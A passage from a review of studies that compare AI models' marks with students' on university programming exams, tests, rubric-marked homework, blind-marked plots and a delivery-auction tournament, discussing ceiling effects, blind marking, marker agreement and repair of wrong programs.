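Savelka and colleagues also read through the 67 code-based multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 got wrong. In 13 of them, GPT-4's explanation showed that the question was ambiguous and its answer defensible, so the answer key accounted for some of the lost marks. In another 13, GPT-4 answered according to what the code was evidently meant to do. For example, one program calculated a result, but its author had disabled the line that prints it, and GPT-4 answered as if the line still worked. The largest group, 19 questions, needed several consecutive steps of reasoning.

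A pass mark for a model's code shows whether a student could get through the course by copying it, which is a teacher's most urgent question, but it can't show how the model compares with the students.

### A script slipped into the pile

Software gave most of the marks in these studies, but a person has to mark exams with drawings, proofs and partial credit. A marker who knows that a machine wrote an answer may be stricter or more lenient with it. Blind marking, in which the markers don't know who or what produced the work, removes that problem.

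Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, had ChatGPT take a second-year exam on algorithms and data structures at the University of Tübingen. The exam mixed multiple-choice questions with short proofs, drawings of graphs and pseudo-code, which sets out an algorithm in program-like steps that no computer has to run. On the day of the exam, in February 2023, they put the questions to ChatGPT in 19 separate conversations and asked for short, precise answers. ChatGPT could read only text at the time, so they gave it the typesetting code for the figures. They copied its answers by hand onto an ordinary answer sheet, under the name Chatama Gopelte, and put it in among those of about 200 students. Ten teaching assistants marked one exercise each, and none appeared to notice that ChatGPT had produced the answers.

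ChatGPT scored 20.5 out of 40, half a point above the pass mark, while the students averaged 23.9. ChatGPT would have scored exactly 20 if one marking assistant had not overlooked a partial mistake. An error of that size hardly affects an average of 200 students, but it accounted for ChatGPT's entire margin above the pass mark.

ChatGPT and the students earned their points on different exercises. Students tended to struggle with the exercise on dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem using stored answers to smaller ones, but ChatGPT got 4 points for it. ChatGPT did badly on exercises that asked for the steps of a standard algorithm on a given example, which were among the easiest for the students. For one drawing, it produced a graph with many loops when the correct answer could not contain any.

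When GPT-4 came out the following month, Bordt and von Luxburg repeated the test and gave it 24 points, level with the average student. The marking was no longer blind, and they call the figure an estimate. GPT-4 did worse than its predecessor on two of the ten exercises, but each model answered only once, so this could easily be chance.

The exact questions can't have been in ChatGPT's training data, since the exam took place that day. But universities worldwide set very similar exams, and Bordt and von Luxburg warn that a pass doesn't show that the model understands the subject.

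### Five chatbots in a first-year Java course

*How Proficient Is Generative AI in an Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Course?* (Lepp and Kaimre, 2025) reports how ChatGPT-3.5 and Microsoft Copilot did on the tests and exam of a first-year Java course at the University of Tartu. In August 2026, Lepp and Kaimre published a second round with the same questions and five chatbots. Few other studies compare two generations of models using the same assessments, students and marking scheme.

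The course teaches object-oriented programming, in which programmers build programs from classes that describe kinds of things. Most of the 270 to 330 students who take it each year have done a Python course but have never used Java. The course has two programming tests worth 16 points each and a final exam worth 33. In each test, students have 105 minutes to write a whole program from a detailed outline. In one version, they write a program for renting out laptops and tablets, and the outline specifies which classes it must contain and what each must do. The exam has 13 short questions worth 2 points each, a longer question worth 6 that requires explanations, and 1 point for a declaration of honesty, which is included in the chatbots' totals.

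In a survey in week 10, 87.8% of respondents said they had used an AI assistant in the course. Lepp and Kaimre tested the five assistants that students mentioned most, using the free versions of four and the paid version of Copilot, which the university gives its students. They gave each assistant three versions of each programming test and ten exam questions on each topic, all in Estonian, and the course instructor marked its first answers.

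| | Test 1 (of 16) | Test 2 (of 16) | Exam (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 (2025 round) | 14.65 | 12.13 | 23.82 |
| Copilot (2025 round) | 15.85 | 14.87 | 27.13 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 15.75 | 15.00 | 31.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.75 | 15.67 | 29.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.00 | 16.00 | 30.73 |
| Copilot (2026 round) | 10.67 | 16.00 | 29.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.00 | 10.67 | 30.95 |
| Student mean | 14.61 | 13.39 | 26.90 |
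| Student median | 15.70 | 14.75 | 27.33 |

#### One program that does not compile

The two averages of 10.67 in the table, Copilot's on test 1 and Claude's on test 2, are the cases from section 2 in which one program did not compile and scored zero. Copilot's marks were 16, 16 and 0. The program that scored zero was meant to print a single quotation mark but used `'''` where Java needs `'\''`, so it was missing only a backslash. From the averages alone, Copilot would seem to have got much worse at test 1 between 2025 and 2026.

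A zero lowers an average more when the average includes fewer marks. If one of the 285 students who took test 1 scores 0 instead of 15, the class average falls by about 0.05, whereas the same change to one of Copilot's three programs lowers its average by 5. A chatbot with three programs will therefore usually look better than it is if none of them failed, or much worse if one did.

Together, the five chatbots wrote 15 programs for each test, and two of the 30 did not compile and were marked zero. Counting those zeros, the chatbots' programs averaged 14.83 on test 1, barely ahead of the students, and 14.67 on test 2, a little more than a point ahead. Without the zeros, the lowest mark was 15.

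#### A test with no room at the top

Test 1, where the student median was 15.7 out of 16, was the example of the ceiling effect in Section 2. ChatGPT and DeepSeek each lost a quarter of a point on every version for the same small omission, and Gemini and Claude lost nothing. The median student was therefore 0.3 points below a perfect chatbot, which is about the deduction for that one omission.

Very low marks pull down the student mean, as section 1 described for one version of the test, so a model can score above the mean and still do worse than most students. On another version, in the 2025 round, ChatGPT-3.5 scored 15.25, which was above the students' mean of 14.95 but below their lower quartile, so at least three quarters of them did better. Lepp and Kaimre give both figures, and the quartile is the better guide to where ChatGPT stood.

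Test 2 leaves a bit more space, with a median of 14.75, and the exam leaves more still.

#### The exam and its recurring mistakes

On the exam, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude scored above the upper quartile, the mark that separates the top quarter of students from the rest. DeepSeek and Copilot scored at least a point lower than those three.

The finding that no chatbot reached the top tenth deserves some caution, because the chatbots' marks are averages and the students' are not. Each student answered one question per topic and could be lucky or unlucky with it, while each chatbot answered ten per topic and Lepp and Kaimre averaged the results, which evens out the luck. If ChatGPT's marks on different topics vary independently, the spread they report for each topic implies that its mark in a single sitting would typically differ from its average by about 1.5 points. If the students' marks roughly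 follow a bell curve, the top tenth starts at about 31.5, half a point above ChatGPT's average. ChatGPT would therefore probably have made the top tenth in a fair number of single sittings and dropped to about 29 in others.

Most of the lost marks came from two subjects. For ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, five of the fifteen questions account for between 63% and 75% of the points lost. One of the five asks about images, which section 2 described. On it those four chatbots averaged between 0.8 and 1.4 points out of 2. The other four are about interfaces (lists of promised operations) and abstract classes (unfinished classes that other classes complete). The chatbots gave several wrong answers more than once:

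| Wrong answer | Who gave it | Java's actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| A class has to implement an interface if it has a method with the same name | DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Claude | A class implements an interface only if its author declares it |
| An abstract class has to supply every method of its interface | DeepSeek, Copilot, Claude | It can leave them for other classes to supply |
| An interface cannot contain constants | All five | It can |
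| The word `abstract` cannot appear in an interface | All except Gemini | It can, though it adds nothing in most cases |
| An error raised while handling another error goes to the next handler in the same block | ChatGPT, Copilot | It leaves the block |

None of these mistakes happened every time. On the question that produced the answer about constants, for example, the chatbots averaged at least 1.8 out of 2. Lepp and Kaimre point out that beginners have many of the same misconceptions.

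On the long question, which asks for every valid way to fill the gaps in a program, the chatbots often gave only one correct way. When their answers were right, their explanations were generally good.

As noted in Section 1, these systems write whole programs better than they answer questions about the concepts behind them. Perhaps a program that contains an interface follows a pattern familiar to a chatbot, while the exam question is about a case that rarely comes up in working code. But the comparison is imperfect because the exam questions, unlike the programming tests, were designed to catch people out.

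#### What changed in a year

In 2025 both chatbots got every question about stacks wrong. A stack is a list from which a program takes the most recently added item first. They also had trouble with the order in which Java looks for a method in a family of classes. These mistakes had nearly disappeared in 2026. On test 2, ChatGPT-3.5's programs had mishandled user input and sorted lists in the wrong direction, and ChatGPT-5.2's programs did neither.

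ChatGPT still did not specify the encoding when it opened a file, still left methods open to the rest of the program when the task implied that they should be private, and still misunderstood interfaces. These faults lose few marks, but one might have expected a better model to avoid them first, since each is a matter of following the task or a written rule.

The 2025 and 2026 rounds are not quite the same experiment. In 2025 Copilot accepted at most 4,000 characters at a time, so Lepp and Kaimre had to split some tasks. They also used free versions where they could, because students do, so the ChatGPT they tested in 2025 was not the strongest model on sale. The rise in ChatGPT's exam mark is therefore a difference between the versions students could use for free in each year.

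### What tests written for students leave unchecked

Teachers write test suites with students' mistakes in mind, so a suite is less informative about a model's code if the model makes different mistakes or none of the expected ones.

An automatic test can miss a program's failure to name the file encoding. A computer stores letters as numbers, and an encoding is the table that links the two. English letters have the same numbers in nearly all common encodings, but Estonian letters such as õ and ü do not. A program that doesn't name the encoding uses a default, which works if it matches the file. ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's programs didn't name it, but they would always pass a test that used only English names or ran on a computer with a matching default. Under Lepp and Kaimre's marking scheme, a person checked for the encoding and the programs lost a quarter of a point for leaving it out, because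 the task had explicitly asked for it.

The course's automatic tests check even less, confirming only that the required classes and methods exist. Students have to find out for themselves whether the program does what it should. An instructor decides the rest of the mark, so the comparison between chatbots and students is detailed but slow.

Some departures from the task lost no marks. The outline told students to add methods for reading and changing a class's data "if necessary", and all five chatbots wrote complete sets. DeepSeek added an unrequested feature for saving objects to disk, and Gemini and Claude wrote methods that their programs never used. On the second test, all the chatbots sorted with a technique from outside the course's core materials. Lepp and Kaimre recorded these as observations rather than errors, and a program with all of them can still score 16.

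An autograder can enforce a rule about method if the teacher thinks of it in advance. The CS1 tests given to Codex banned certain commands, and Codex lost marks for using them. But teachers ban the shortcuts that students are likely to take, such as `split()`, and can't practically list every technique a model might have learned from millions of programs.

The teachers who wrote these tests could also assume that whoever passed them knew something. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an online workshop of about seventy computing teachers in July 2026. One taught a systems programming course with 700 students and had replaced code marking in the final project with a written explanation and a short video. A script checked only that each project compiled. When the teacher finally looked at the code, much of it was poor and plainly did not meet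 the specification, and the teacher doubted that teaching assistants could have seen this without a lot of training. Failure rates on the course's in-person tests had also risen. This is one anonymous account, and the workshop's organisers stress that they measured nothing, but it describes what happened when nobody checked whether the code was correct, which is the one thing the older tests do well.

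### Coding agents

The Tartu chatbots are several releases old, and a coding agent would almost certainly have repaired both of the programs that scored zero. With those repairs, the five chatbots' averages run from 15.67 to 16 on test 1 and from 15 to 16 on test 2. Agents would presumably do at least as well, so their marks would barely differ.

GPT-4's rounds with the autograder were an early, clumsy version of how an agent works. Feedback alone raised its score on the projects by 12 percentage points. It got stuck mainly where it could not open a large file, run a command or see a report, all of which agents can do.

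No published study seems to have given a coding agent the tests of an introductory course and compared its marks with the students'. The closest is *ProjDevBench* (section 2), which has agent results on undergraduate projects but uses reference solutions instead of students' work for the human side. Part of the reason for the gap is that published research lags behind the tools, by 12 to 18 months according to Akbar and colleagues. Teachers may also no longer find the question interesting. One participant in the workshop said that programming assignments that resist AI are no longer possible, and the discussion leader corrected this, saying that they are possible but last perhaps a semester.

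Researchers have instead started to study students who work with agents. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students built a website, some with an agent that edited their code directly and some with a chatbot that left them to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent did better on the first task but understood their code less well. They were no more accurate than the others when extending the website, although they preferred the agent.

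*Is This Code Mine?* (2026) followed 18 pairs of students who built whole applications with agents. The students were supposed to stay in charge by working from written specifications, but the agents wrote 69% of those too, sometimes from a prompt of a few words. In a survey, 33 of the students credited themselves with half of the ideas and a fifth of the code, and most said they could not explain the code to a colleague or change it without the agent. Marks for such projects would mostly compare one agent's work with another's.

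## Tasks judged by people or by competition

Tests can't rank two programs that both pass all of them. For some tasks, no test suite could rank the programs, because there is no single correct output. For example, one graph may be clearer than another, or one delivery route less costly. In these cases, researchers either ask people to mark the work or have the programs compete and count the wins.

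### Marking by rubric

A rubric lists marking criteria and describes what earns each level on each of them. Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, used one to mark nine models on the homework of a second-year course at McGill University. The course uses OCaml, one of the rarer languages in models' training data. The homework, from fall 2022, has 10 assignments with 53 tasks, from short exercises on lists to an interpreter (a program that runs other programs). The researchers gave each model a whole assignment at a time, asked for code only, and repeated this five times. The compiler and an autograder checked each answer, and then two experienced teaching assistants read it.

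The rubric has four levels, and this is how it describes the highest and lowest:

| Criterion | Mastery (4 points) | Beginning (1 point) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Passes every test, with no style issues | Compiles but passes fewer than 25% of the tests |
| Algorithm design | Uses the techniques that the task asks for | Uses an unsuitable technique or banned functions |
| Readability | Contains only the required code | No separate description |

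Proficient (3 points) and developing (2 points) lie between them. The grade is the average of the three criteria, and a program that does not compile scores zero. For example, a program that passes 80% of the tests (3), uses the right technique (4) and includes unrequested test cases (3) averages 3.33.

The teaching assistants could catch faults that the autograder missed. A program that doesn't work the way the task requires may still return the right answers, but it can't reach mastery. GPT-4o used higher-order functions (functions that take other functions as input) in an assignment that banned them. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote its own helper functions in an assignment that required higher-order ones.

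The best three models were o3-mini, which reached mastery on 73.6% of the tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (71.3%) and GPT-4o (69.8%). The nine models averaged 52.6%, and the weakest, a small open model from Meta, reached 15.8%. Few answers fell in the middle of the scale, so the finer levels added little to a count of mastery answers. Among GPT-4o's answers, 3.0% were proficient, 3.0% were developing, 12.5% were at the beginning level and 11.7% did not compile.

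In this rubric, readability mostly means brevity, so a program with meaningless variable names could earn all four points as long as it contained nothing extra. The researchers also converted the results into McGill's letter grades, which gave o3-mini a B+ and the next two models a B. They did not report how students did on the same homework, so the grades can't show where a model would rank in the class.

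### Fourteen plots, marked blind

Yeadon, Peach and Testrow (2024), in *A comparison of human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 performance*, compared models with students using blind marking. The assignments came from a ten-week Python course for second- and third-year physics and natural sciences students at Durham University. Students complete eight weekly notebooks, which combine instructions with runnable code. Software marks the short exercises, which carry 30–60% of the marks, and staff mark 14 plots, such as one showing the paths of a cannonball fired at different angles.

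The researchers randomly drew 55 of the 103 students in the 2023/24 class who consented, and used 50 of them as the student baseline. They also made 50 submissions using AI, ten of each of five kinds. For four of the kinds, they gave GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 either the notebook text with minimal changes or prepared prompts that explained the task more fully. In the fifth kind, half the plots came from GPT-4 with prepared prompts and half from students.

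Three markers, all with physics PhDs and experience teaching computational physics, scored each plot out of 5. They also rated each submission from "definitely AI" (0) to "definitely human" (3).

| Submissions | Number | Mean mark | Mean authorship rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 50 | 91.9% or 91.1% | 2.37 |
| GPT-4, prepared prompts | 10 | 81.1% | 1.17 |
| Half students, half GPT-4 | 10 | 76.0% | 1.30 |
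| GPT-4, notebook text | 10 | 71.9% | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5, prepared prompts | 10 | 48.8% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5, notebook text | 10 | 30.9% | 0.03 |

In both the preprint and the journal version, the student mean is 91.9% in the abstract and 91.1% in the text. By either figure, the students averaged at least ten points more than the best AI submissions.

#### What the marks measure

The markers saw a PDF of plots but not the code that produced them. Tidy and messy code can draw the same graph, so the study compares the programs' output rather than the quality of the code.

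The researchers also helped the models by filling in correct answers to all the automatically marked exercises that came before the plot, so that the model started from working functions. Before sending a notebook to a model, they also converted tables into a form it could read and removed course links and submission instructions. The prepared prompts added clearer definitions, the aim of each plot and suggestions for presenting it well. These prompts raised GPT-4's mark by 9 points and GPT-3.5's by 18.

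Preparing the prompt made an especially large difference on one plot, which had to compare three methods for finding where x − tanh(2x) equals zero, near x = 0.96. GPT-4 averaged 1.5 out of 5 with the notebook text and 4.07 with the prepared prompt. The function is also zero at x = 0, and a method that starts in the wrong place can find that solution instead. Students probably saw a graph of the function in their notebooks, which would have shown them the second solution.

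The researchers also reran a model when its reply contained stray text or broken code and produced no image, until they had ten submissions of each kind. They discarded blank figures too. Suppose a model produces a plot in only seven runs out of ten, and those plots average 4 out of 5. Its mark is 80% if the researcher repeats the failures and 56% if each failure scores zero. Repeating failed runs is not unfair in itself, since students could rerun their code too, but GPT-4's 81.1% reflects use by someone who notices a failure and tries again.

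All of this favoured the models, and the students still did better. But the students worked unsupervised in 2023/24, so some may have used AI even though the course banned it. The researchers doubt this mattered much, since the students' marks were clearly higher than those of GPT-4 or the mixed submissions. But a student who corrected GPT-4's plots could have scored that well.

### How blind the markers were

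When the researchers reduced the ratings to "human" or "AI", the markers were right 85.3% of the time (89%, 77% and 90% individually), compared with about 50% for guessing. Students produced 92.1% of the work that markers rated "definitely human" and 8.4% of the work they rated "definitely AI". The AI plots were often slightly misaligned, with odd font sizes and the plotting library's default colours, whereas some students chose bold or even garish colours. In an earlier study of physics essays, markers did no better than chance.

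The overall rate includes GPT-3.5's plots, which were mostly poor and probably easy to spot. The researchers don't give a separate rate for GPT-4 with prepared prompts, whose average rating was closest to "probably AI".

Marking is no longer blind when a marker recognises a machine's work, and there is some reason to suspect that this lowered marks for the mixed submissions. If half the plots were worth GPT-4's average of 81% and half the students' average of 91%, the mixture should have scored about 86%, but it scored 76%. The researchers suggest that the five students who supplied plots were weaker than average. To explain the whole gap, their plots would have had to average about 71%, some 20 points below the rest of the class. But the standard error of the student mean was 0.4 points over 150 marks, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points (0.4 × √150), so five randomly drawn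 students would hardly ever be that weak. Markers who spotted the GPT-4 plots may have marked the students' plots beside them more harshly, although the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

The markers agreed closely. In the preprint, which has the same title, Yeadon, Testrow and Peach (2024) report an intraclass correlation of 0.932. This is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between submissions rather than between markers, so 1 would mean perfect agreement. The figure is high partly because the submissions differed so much in quality. The group averages in the table imply a standard deviation of about 20 points between submissions, so a correlation of 0.932 leaves about 5 points of disagreement between markers, which is about as large as the whole spread among the students. The markers could reliably tell GPT-3.5's plots from a student's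 but probably couldn't have ranked two students' plots.

Graders may not agree well on programming work either. In *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses*, three graders per course marked a shuffled mix of answers by ChatGPT and by students at New York University Abu Dhabi. Agreement was below the researchers' threshold of 0.6 in six courses, including Object Oriented Programming.

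Better blinding is possible. Bordt and von Luxburg copied ChatGPT's exam answers out by hand. For *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025), the teaching team found unedited AI answers to algorithms homework easy to tell from students', so a team member removed obvious signs of AI from the typed answers but left the reasoning alone. But an editor has to decide what counts as presentation, and presentation earned some of the marks in the Durham course.

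Models can also do the marking. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 1,400 plots that people had already marked. The models ranked the plots much as the human markers had, with a rank correlation above 0.83, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On 55 scripts of physics essays, the correlation was close to zero. Showing the models some marked essays brought their average mark close to the human average but did not improve their ranking.

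The researchers give the example of five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives the same marks in reverse order gets the right average and spread but ranks the essays backwards. The plots varied widely in quality, which probably made them easier to rank than the essays, so a model that marks plots well may still be poor at telling two good students apart.

### Programs that compete

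In a competition, match results take the place of a marker's judgement. *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (Danassis and Goel, 2025) uses a task from a postgraduate course at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, in which each program runs a small delivery company. ("Vibe coding" means describing software in ordinary language and letting a model write it.) In each match, two companies bid for 50 parcels, one parcel at a time. Each company names the payment it wants, and the lower bidder wins and must deliver the parcel. After the auction, each program plans routes for its company's two vehicles. Profit is total payments minus the cost of driving, and the company with the higher profit wins the match.

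A good bid depends on what a company has already won. If one of its vans will be driving from Geneva to Zurich anyway, a parcel from Lausanne to Bern is almost on the way and costs the company very little to deliver, while a rival might need a separate trip. The company can bid just below the rival's cost and keep most of the payment. It may even take an early parcel at a loss because the route will make later ones cheap. Nobody can write a program that always bids correctly, because the best bid depends on the opponent and the cheapest routes are too hard to find exactly in the time allowed.

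Danassis and Goel entered 57 programs. Twelve were by students who took the course in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and five were simple baselines by members of an EPFL laboratory. Four models wrote the other 40, with each model writing two programs for each of five kinds of prompt. People wrote two of the prompts, and the others added practice scores, a critique from GPT-5, or GPT-5's rewording of the task. The 12 tournaments used simplified road maps of four countries. In each tournament, every program played every other program twice, swapping companies between the two matches. There were 38,304 matches in all.

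| Programs by | Number | Best win rate | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 | 96.6% | 83.2% | 32.4% |
| Laboratory (baselines) | 5 | 73.6% | 68.9% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 10 | 85.2% | 73.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 61.2% | 44.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 10 | 60.6% | 31.1% | 20.8% |
| DeepThink R1 (DeepSeek) | 10 | 70.9% | 28.5% | 5.1% |

Students took the top five places. Of the 40 model-written programs, 33 finished below a baseline that bids the average cost of ten made-up parcels for every real one, as did four of the 12 student programs. Sixteen model-written programs also finished below the simplest baseline, which uses one vehicle and delivers parcels one by one.

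The same model and prompt could produce programs that performed very differently. With the critique prompt, one of GPT-5's programs won 74.6% of its matches and the other won 22.3%. A study with one program per model could easily have ranked the models differently.

The model-written programs rarely had syntax errors, but they often ran out of time, failed to deliver parcels they had won or overloaded a vehicle. Danassis and Goel gave the error messages back to the model until the program worked. Sometimes 5 to 15 rounds did not fix a bug, and they had to start again with a new program. The students' programs crashed 425 times, and 184 of those crashes came from a single student's program. Nobody repaired these programs, and every crash counted as a loss, so the students might have done even better with the same help.

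Danassis and Goel also gave the winning student's code to GPT-5 Pro and asked it to improve it. The new version came tenth, averaging 90 wins in 112 matches per tournament, down from 108 for the original. This was one attempt, and the gap between GPT-5's two critique-prompt programs shows that results can vary widely between attempts.

#### Objections to the result

Eight of the twelve students had reached the final eight of their class tournament, and the other four had done best against the baselines, so the median of 83.2% is weak evidence about the median student in the course. The result does show that strong students could write better programs than these models did.

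The students also had two to three weeks, alongside their other courses, and could test their programs and work out why they lost. Only one of the five prompting methods gave the model scores from practice matches, and those came from a program playing against itself. Some of the students' lead may therefore come from feedback rather than skill.

Win rates also depend on the other competitors. Since 40 of the 57 programs came from models, a program could rank higher by exploiting weaknesses common among those 40. The fifth-placed student won 86.2% of matches and GPT-5's best program won 85.2%, so a different set of competitors could have reversed their order. The leading student's margin over GPT-5's best program was much larger.

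The models were publicly available ones from 2025, and stronger systems existed at the time. Danassis and Goel note that a custom OpenAI system had come second to a human in a July 2025 contest in which competitors wrote programs to guide robots across a grid.

### Open-ended results from 2026

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the auction with newer models. The closest evidence comes from coding agents, which can test their programs, as the students could.

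*How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on planning and scheduling problems. The agents improved strong programs written by human experts, and in several areas the gains carried over to cases the agents had not seen. The opposite happened when GPT-5 Pro revised the winning student's program. However, on a leading program for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, the agents gained no more than a person could by adjusting one of the program's settings.

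Without an existing program to start from, the agents beat the human programs on flow-shop scheduling (choosing the order in which jobs pass through a line of machines). They did far worse than expert programs on the travelling salesman problem and on industrial problems from two international competitions.

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 tasks based on published computer science research. In nearly all of them, the agent received a paper's code with the main contribution deleted and had five hours to write something better. It could submit any number of times and received a score each time, but it never saw the original solution or the final tests. To pass, it had to beat the original on every measure and in every final test case. Claude Opus 5.5 passed in 58% of its runs, and every other agent passed in fewer than half. On 16 of the tasks, no agent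 passed.

Researchers and specialists wrote the human programs in these two studies. An agent that can beat published research code on more than half the tasks would probably beat most of the 2020 student programs at planning delivery routes. Whether it would beat them at bidding is less certain, because neither study required a program to anticipate a live opponent's moves.

### Marking students against AI solutions

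If a model can write a decent solution to any assignment, a teacher can use its solutions as a baseline. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (Shrivastava, 2026) proposes that advanced students be allowed to use AI freely and earn extra marks only for improving on a fixed set of AI solutions. The teacher generates these solutions before the assignment starts, using agents that can revise their work, and publishes the solutions' scores.

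The example assignment is a Bloom filter, a compact way to store a set of items and check whether something is in it. It may wrongly report that an absent item is present, but it must never miss one that is there. A program can use less memory, make fewer errors or run faster, but improving one of these usually worsens the others. No single AI solution is best at everything, so the starting line is the frontier of solutions that no other solution matches or beats on every measure.

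Suppose there are only two measures, memory and speed, each scored from 0 to 10 with higher scores better. One AI solution scores (8, 3) and another (4, 7). Each covers a rectangle from (0, 0) to its own point, and together the rectangles cover 24 + 28 − 12 = 40 square units, after subtracting the overlap. A student's program at (7, 2) lies inside the first rectangle and adds nothing. A program at (6, 5) covers 4 new units, because neither AI solution offers that combination of memory and speed. Shrivastava calls the new area the surplus, δ, and sets the grade as

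grade = *g* + φ(max(0, δ − η))

where *g* is the grade for matching the AI, φ is a rule that converts surplus into marks, and η is a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the student at (6, 5) earns marks for 3 units.

The threshold is meant to stop students from buying marks with a larger AI budget. Before the assignment, the teacher has AI systems try to beat the frontier without special insight. The threshold is the largest gain they achieve, plus a safety margin and an allowance for measurement error. Students test their work on a server that gives everyone the same number of attempts and only rough feedback. The teacher does not have to decide whether a student used AI.

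A high score shows that the program is good, but not that the student understands it, so Shrivastava suggests adding design reports or oral questions. The method also works only with qualities that a computer can measure, which leaves out much of what a human marker looks for in readable code. Because the frontier stays fixed while models improve, a student using a model released mid-semester might beat it without learning much.

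Shrivastava planned to try the scheme in a course at Rice University in fall 2026. If no student's program gets past the frontier, the proposal is to revise the tests or move the marks to a harder skill. Bloom filters may still be worth teaching then, but mostly as preparation for something else.

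## Comparing mistakes and the effort needed to repair them

Two sets of programs can have the same pass rate but fail in different ways. Suppose 100 students each write one program for a task, a model writes 100 programs for the same task, and 60 in each set pass. Most of the students' failures might come from a missing bracket, while most of the model's failed programs solve a slightly different task. Some researchers therefore also sort the wrong programs by kind of mistake and measure how much work it takes to repair them.

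### Sorting mistakes and measuring repairs

Four groups are enough for a rough sort:

- The program does not compile, so it never runs.
- It starts but crashes, for example by dividing by zero.
- It runs to the end but gives the wrong output on an edge case, such as an empty list.
- It runs to the end but does something other than what the task asks.

Error messages identify programs that do not compile or that crash. For other wrong programs, someone usually has to read the code to tell a missed edge case from a misread task, and readers disagree. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, had four people label the causes of mistakes in wrong programs. On the first ten, their agreement was 0.37, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. After the team expanded its list of causes from seven to 13, two labellers reached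 0.91 on the remaining programs. The labelling took about 328 hours of work.

The group a mistake falls into also depends on the programming language. A misspelled variable name stops a Java program from compiling, but a Python program with the same mistake runs until it reaches the name and then crashes.

Researchers measure repair in three main ways: the share of wrong programs that someone or something manages to fix, the time each fix takes, and the size of the fix relative to the program. The Rainfall task from section 1 is small enough to show how fix size works. The program should average the readings before 99999, ignoring negative ones. The novice program shown in section 1 ends with `print(total / count)`, so it crashes when there are no valid readings. Here is an invented model program that is also wrong, in a different way:

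```python
readings = []
while (value := int(input())) != 99999:
    if value > 0:
        readings.append(value)
print(sum(readings) / len(readings) if readings else "No valid readings")
```

| Input | Expected output | Novice program | Model program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99999 | No valid readings | crash | No valid readings |
| 2, 0, 4, 99999 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The smallest fix for the novice's program changes the last line to `print(total / count if count else "No valid readings")`. This adds four tokens (each a name, number, symbol or piece of quoted text) to a program of 48, or about 8% of its size. The model's program leaves out dry days, and changing `>` to `>=` fixes it by replacing one of its 45 tokens, or 2%.

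The result depends on who writes the fix. A teacher would probably show the novice an ordinary `if` and `else`, which adds 11 tokens. The size of a fix also doesn't measure the work of finding the mistake. The novice's program crashes, but the model's passes all four tests in section 1 and prints a believable average.

### Copilot against students on five Python assignments

Moradi Dakhel, Majdinasab and colleagues (2022), in *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer*, compared mistakes and repairs directly. GitHub Copilot (not the Microsoft chatbot that took the Tartu tests) was then a new product built on Codex. The student code came from a public collection of 4,225 submissions to five assignments in a Python course, of which 2,442 were correct and 1,783 wrong.

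The researchers gave Copilot the text of each assignment and collected its top ten suggestions, repeating this five times to get 50 programs per task. Each task had about nine tests on average, and a program was correct if it passed all of them. An automatic tool tried to repair each wrong program by finding the correct solution with the most similar structure and changing the program block by block to match it. Relative patch size is the number of changes to the program's structure divided by the size of that structure.

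Each cell gives Copilot's figure, then the students':

| Task | Correct | Wrong programs repaired | Seconds per repair | Relative patch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value's place in a sorted list | 36% / 57% | 94% / 98% | 9.6 / 2.6 | 0.48 / 0.40 |
| Check a list of birthdays for unique dates | 0% / 40% | 92% / 82% | 3.3 / 3.8 | 0.28 / 0.44 |
| Remove duplicates from a list | 56% / 64% | 91% / 96% | 0.6 / 4.4 | 0.26 / 0.30 |
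| Sort people, oldest first | 14% / 54% | 100% / 85% | 0.8 / 8.8 | 0.15 / 0.29 |
| Return the *k* largest numbers | 76% / 79% | 100% / 85% | 10.4 / 12.8 | 0.50 / 0.30 |
| Simple average | 36% / 59% | 95% / 89% | 4.9 / 6.5 | 0.33 / 0.35 |

Copilot's programs were wrong more often than the students'. Even among its top suggestions, only 52% were correct, compared with 59% of the students' programs. However, the repair tool fixed more of Copilot's wrong programs than of the students', and it did so faster and with slightly smaller changes.

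Most of Copilot's advantage in repair time and patch size comes from the sorting task. The assignment asked for older people "at the front", and 92% of Copilot's programs put the youngest first, a mistake that takes only a very small change to fix. Without that task, the average patch size is 0.38 for Copilot and 0.36 for the students, the repair times are about 6.0 and 5.9 seconds, and Copilot's only remaining advantage is its higher repair rate.

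Small repairs add up when more programs need them. Multiplying the share of wrong programs by the patch size for each task, then averaging over the tasks, gives 0.19 for Copilot and 0.15 for the students. Copilot's programs therefore needed more changes in total than the same number of student programs.

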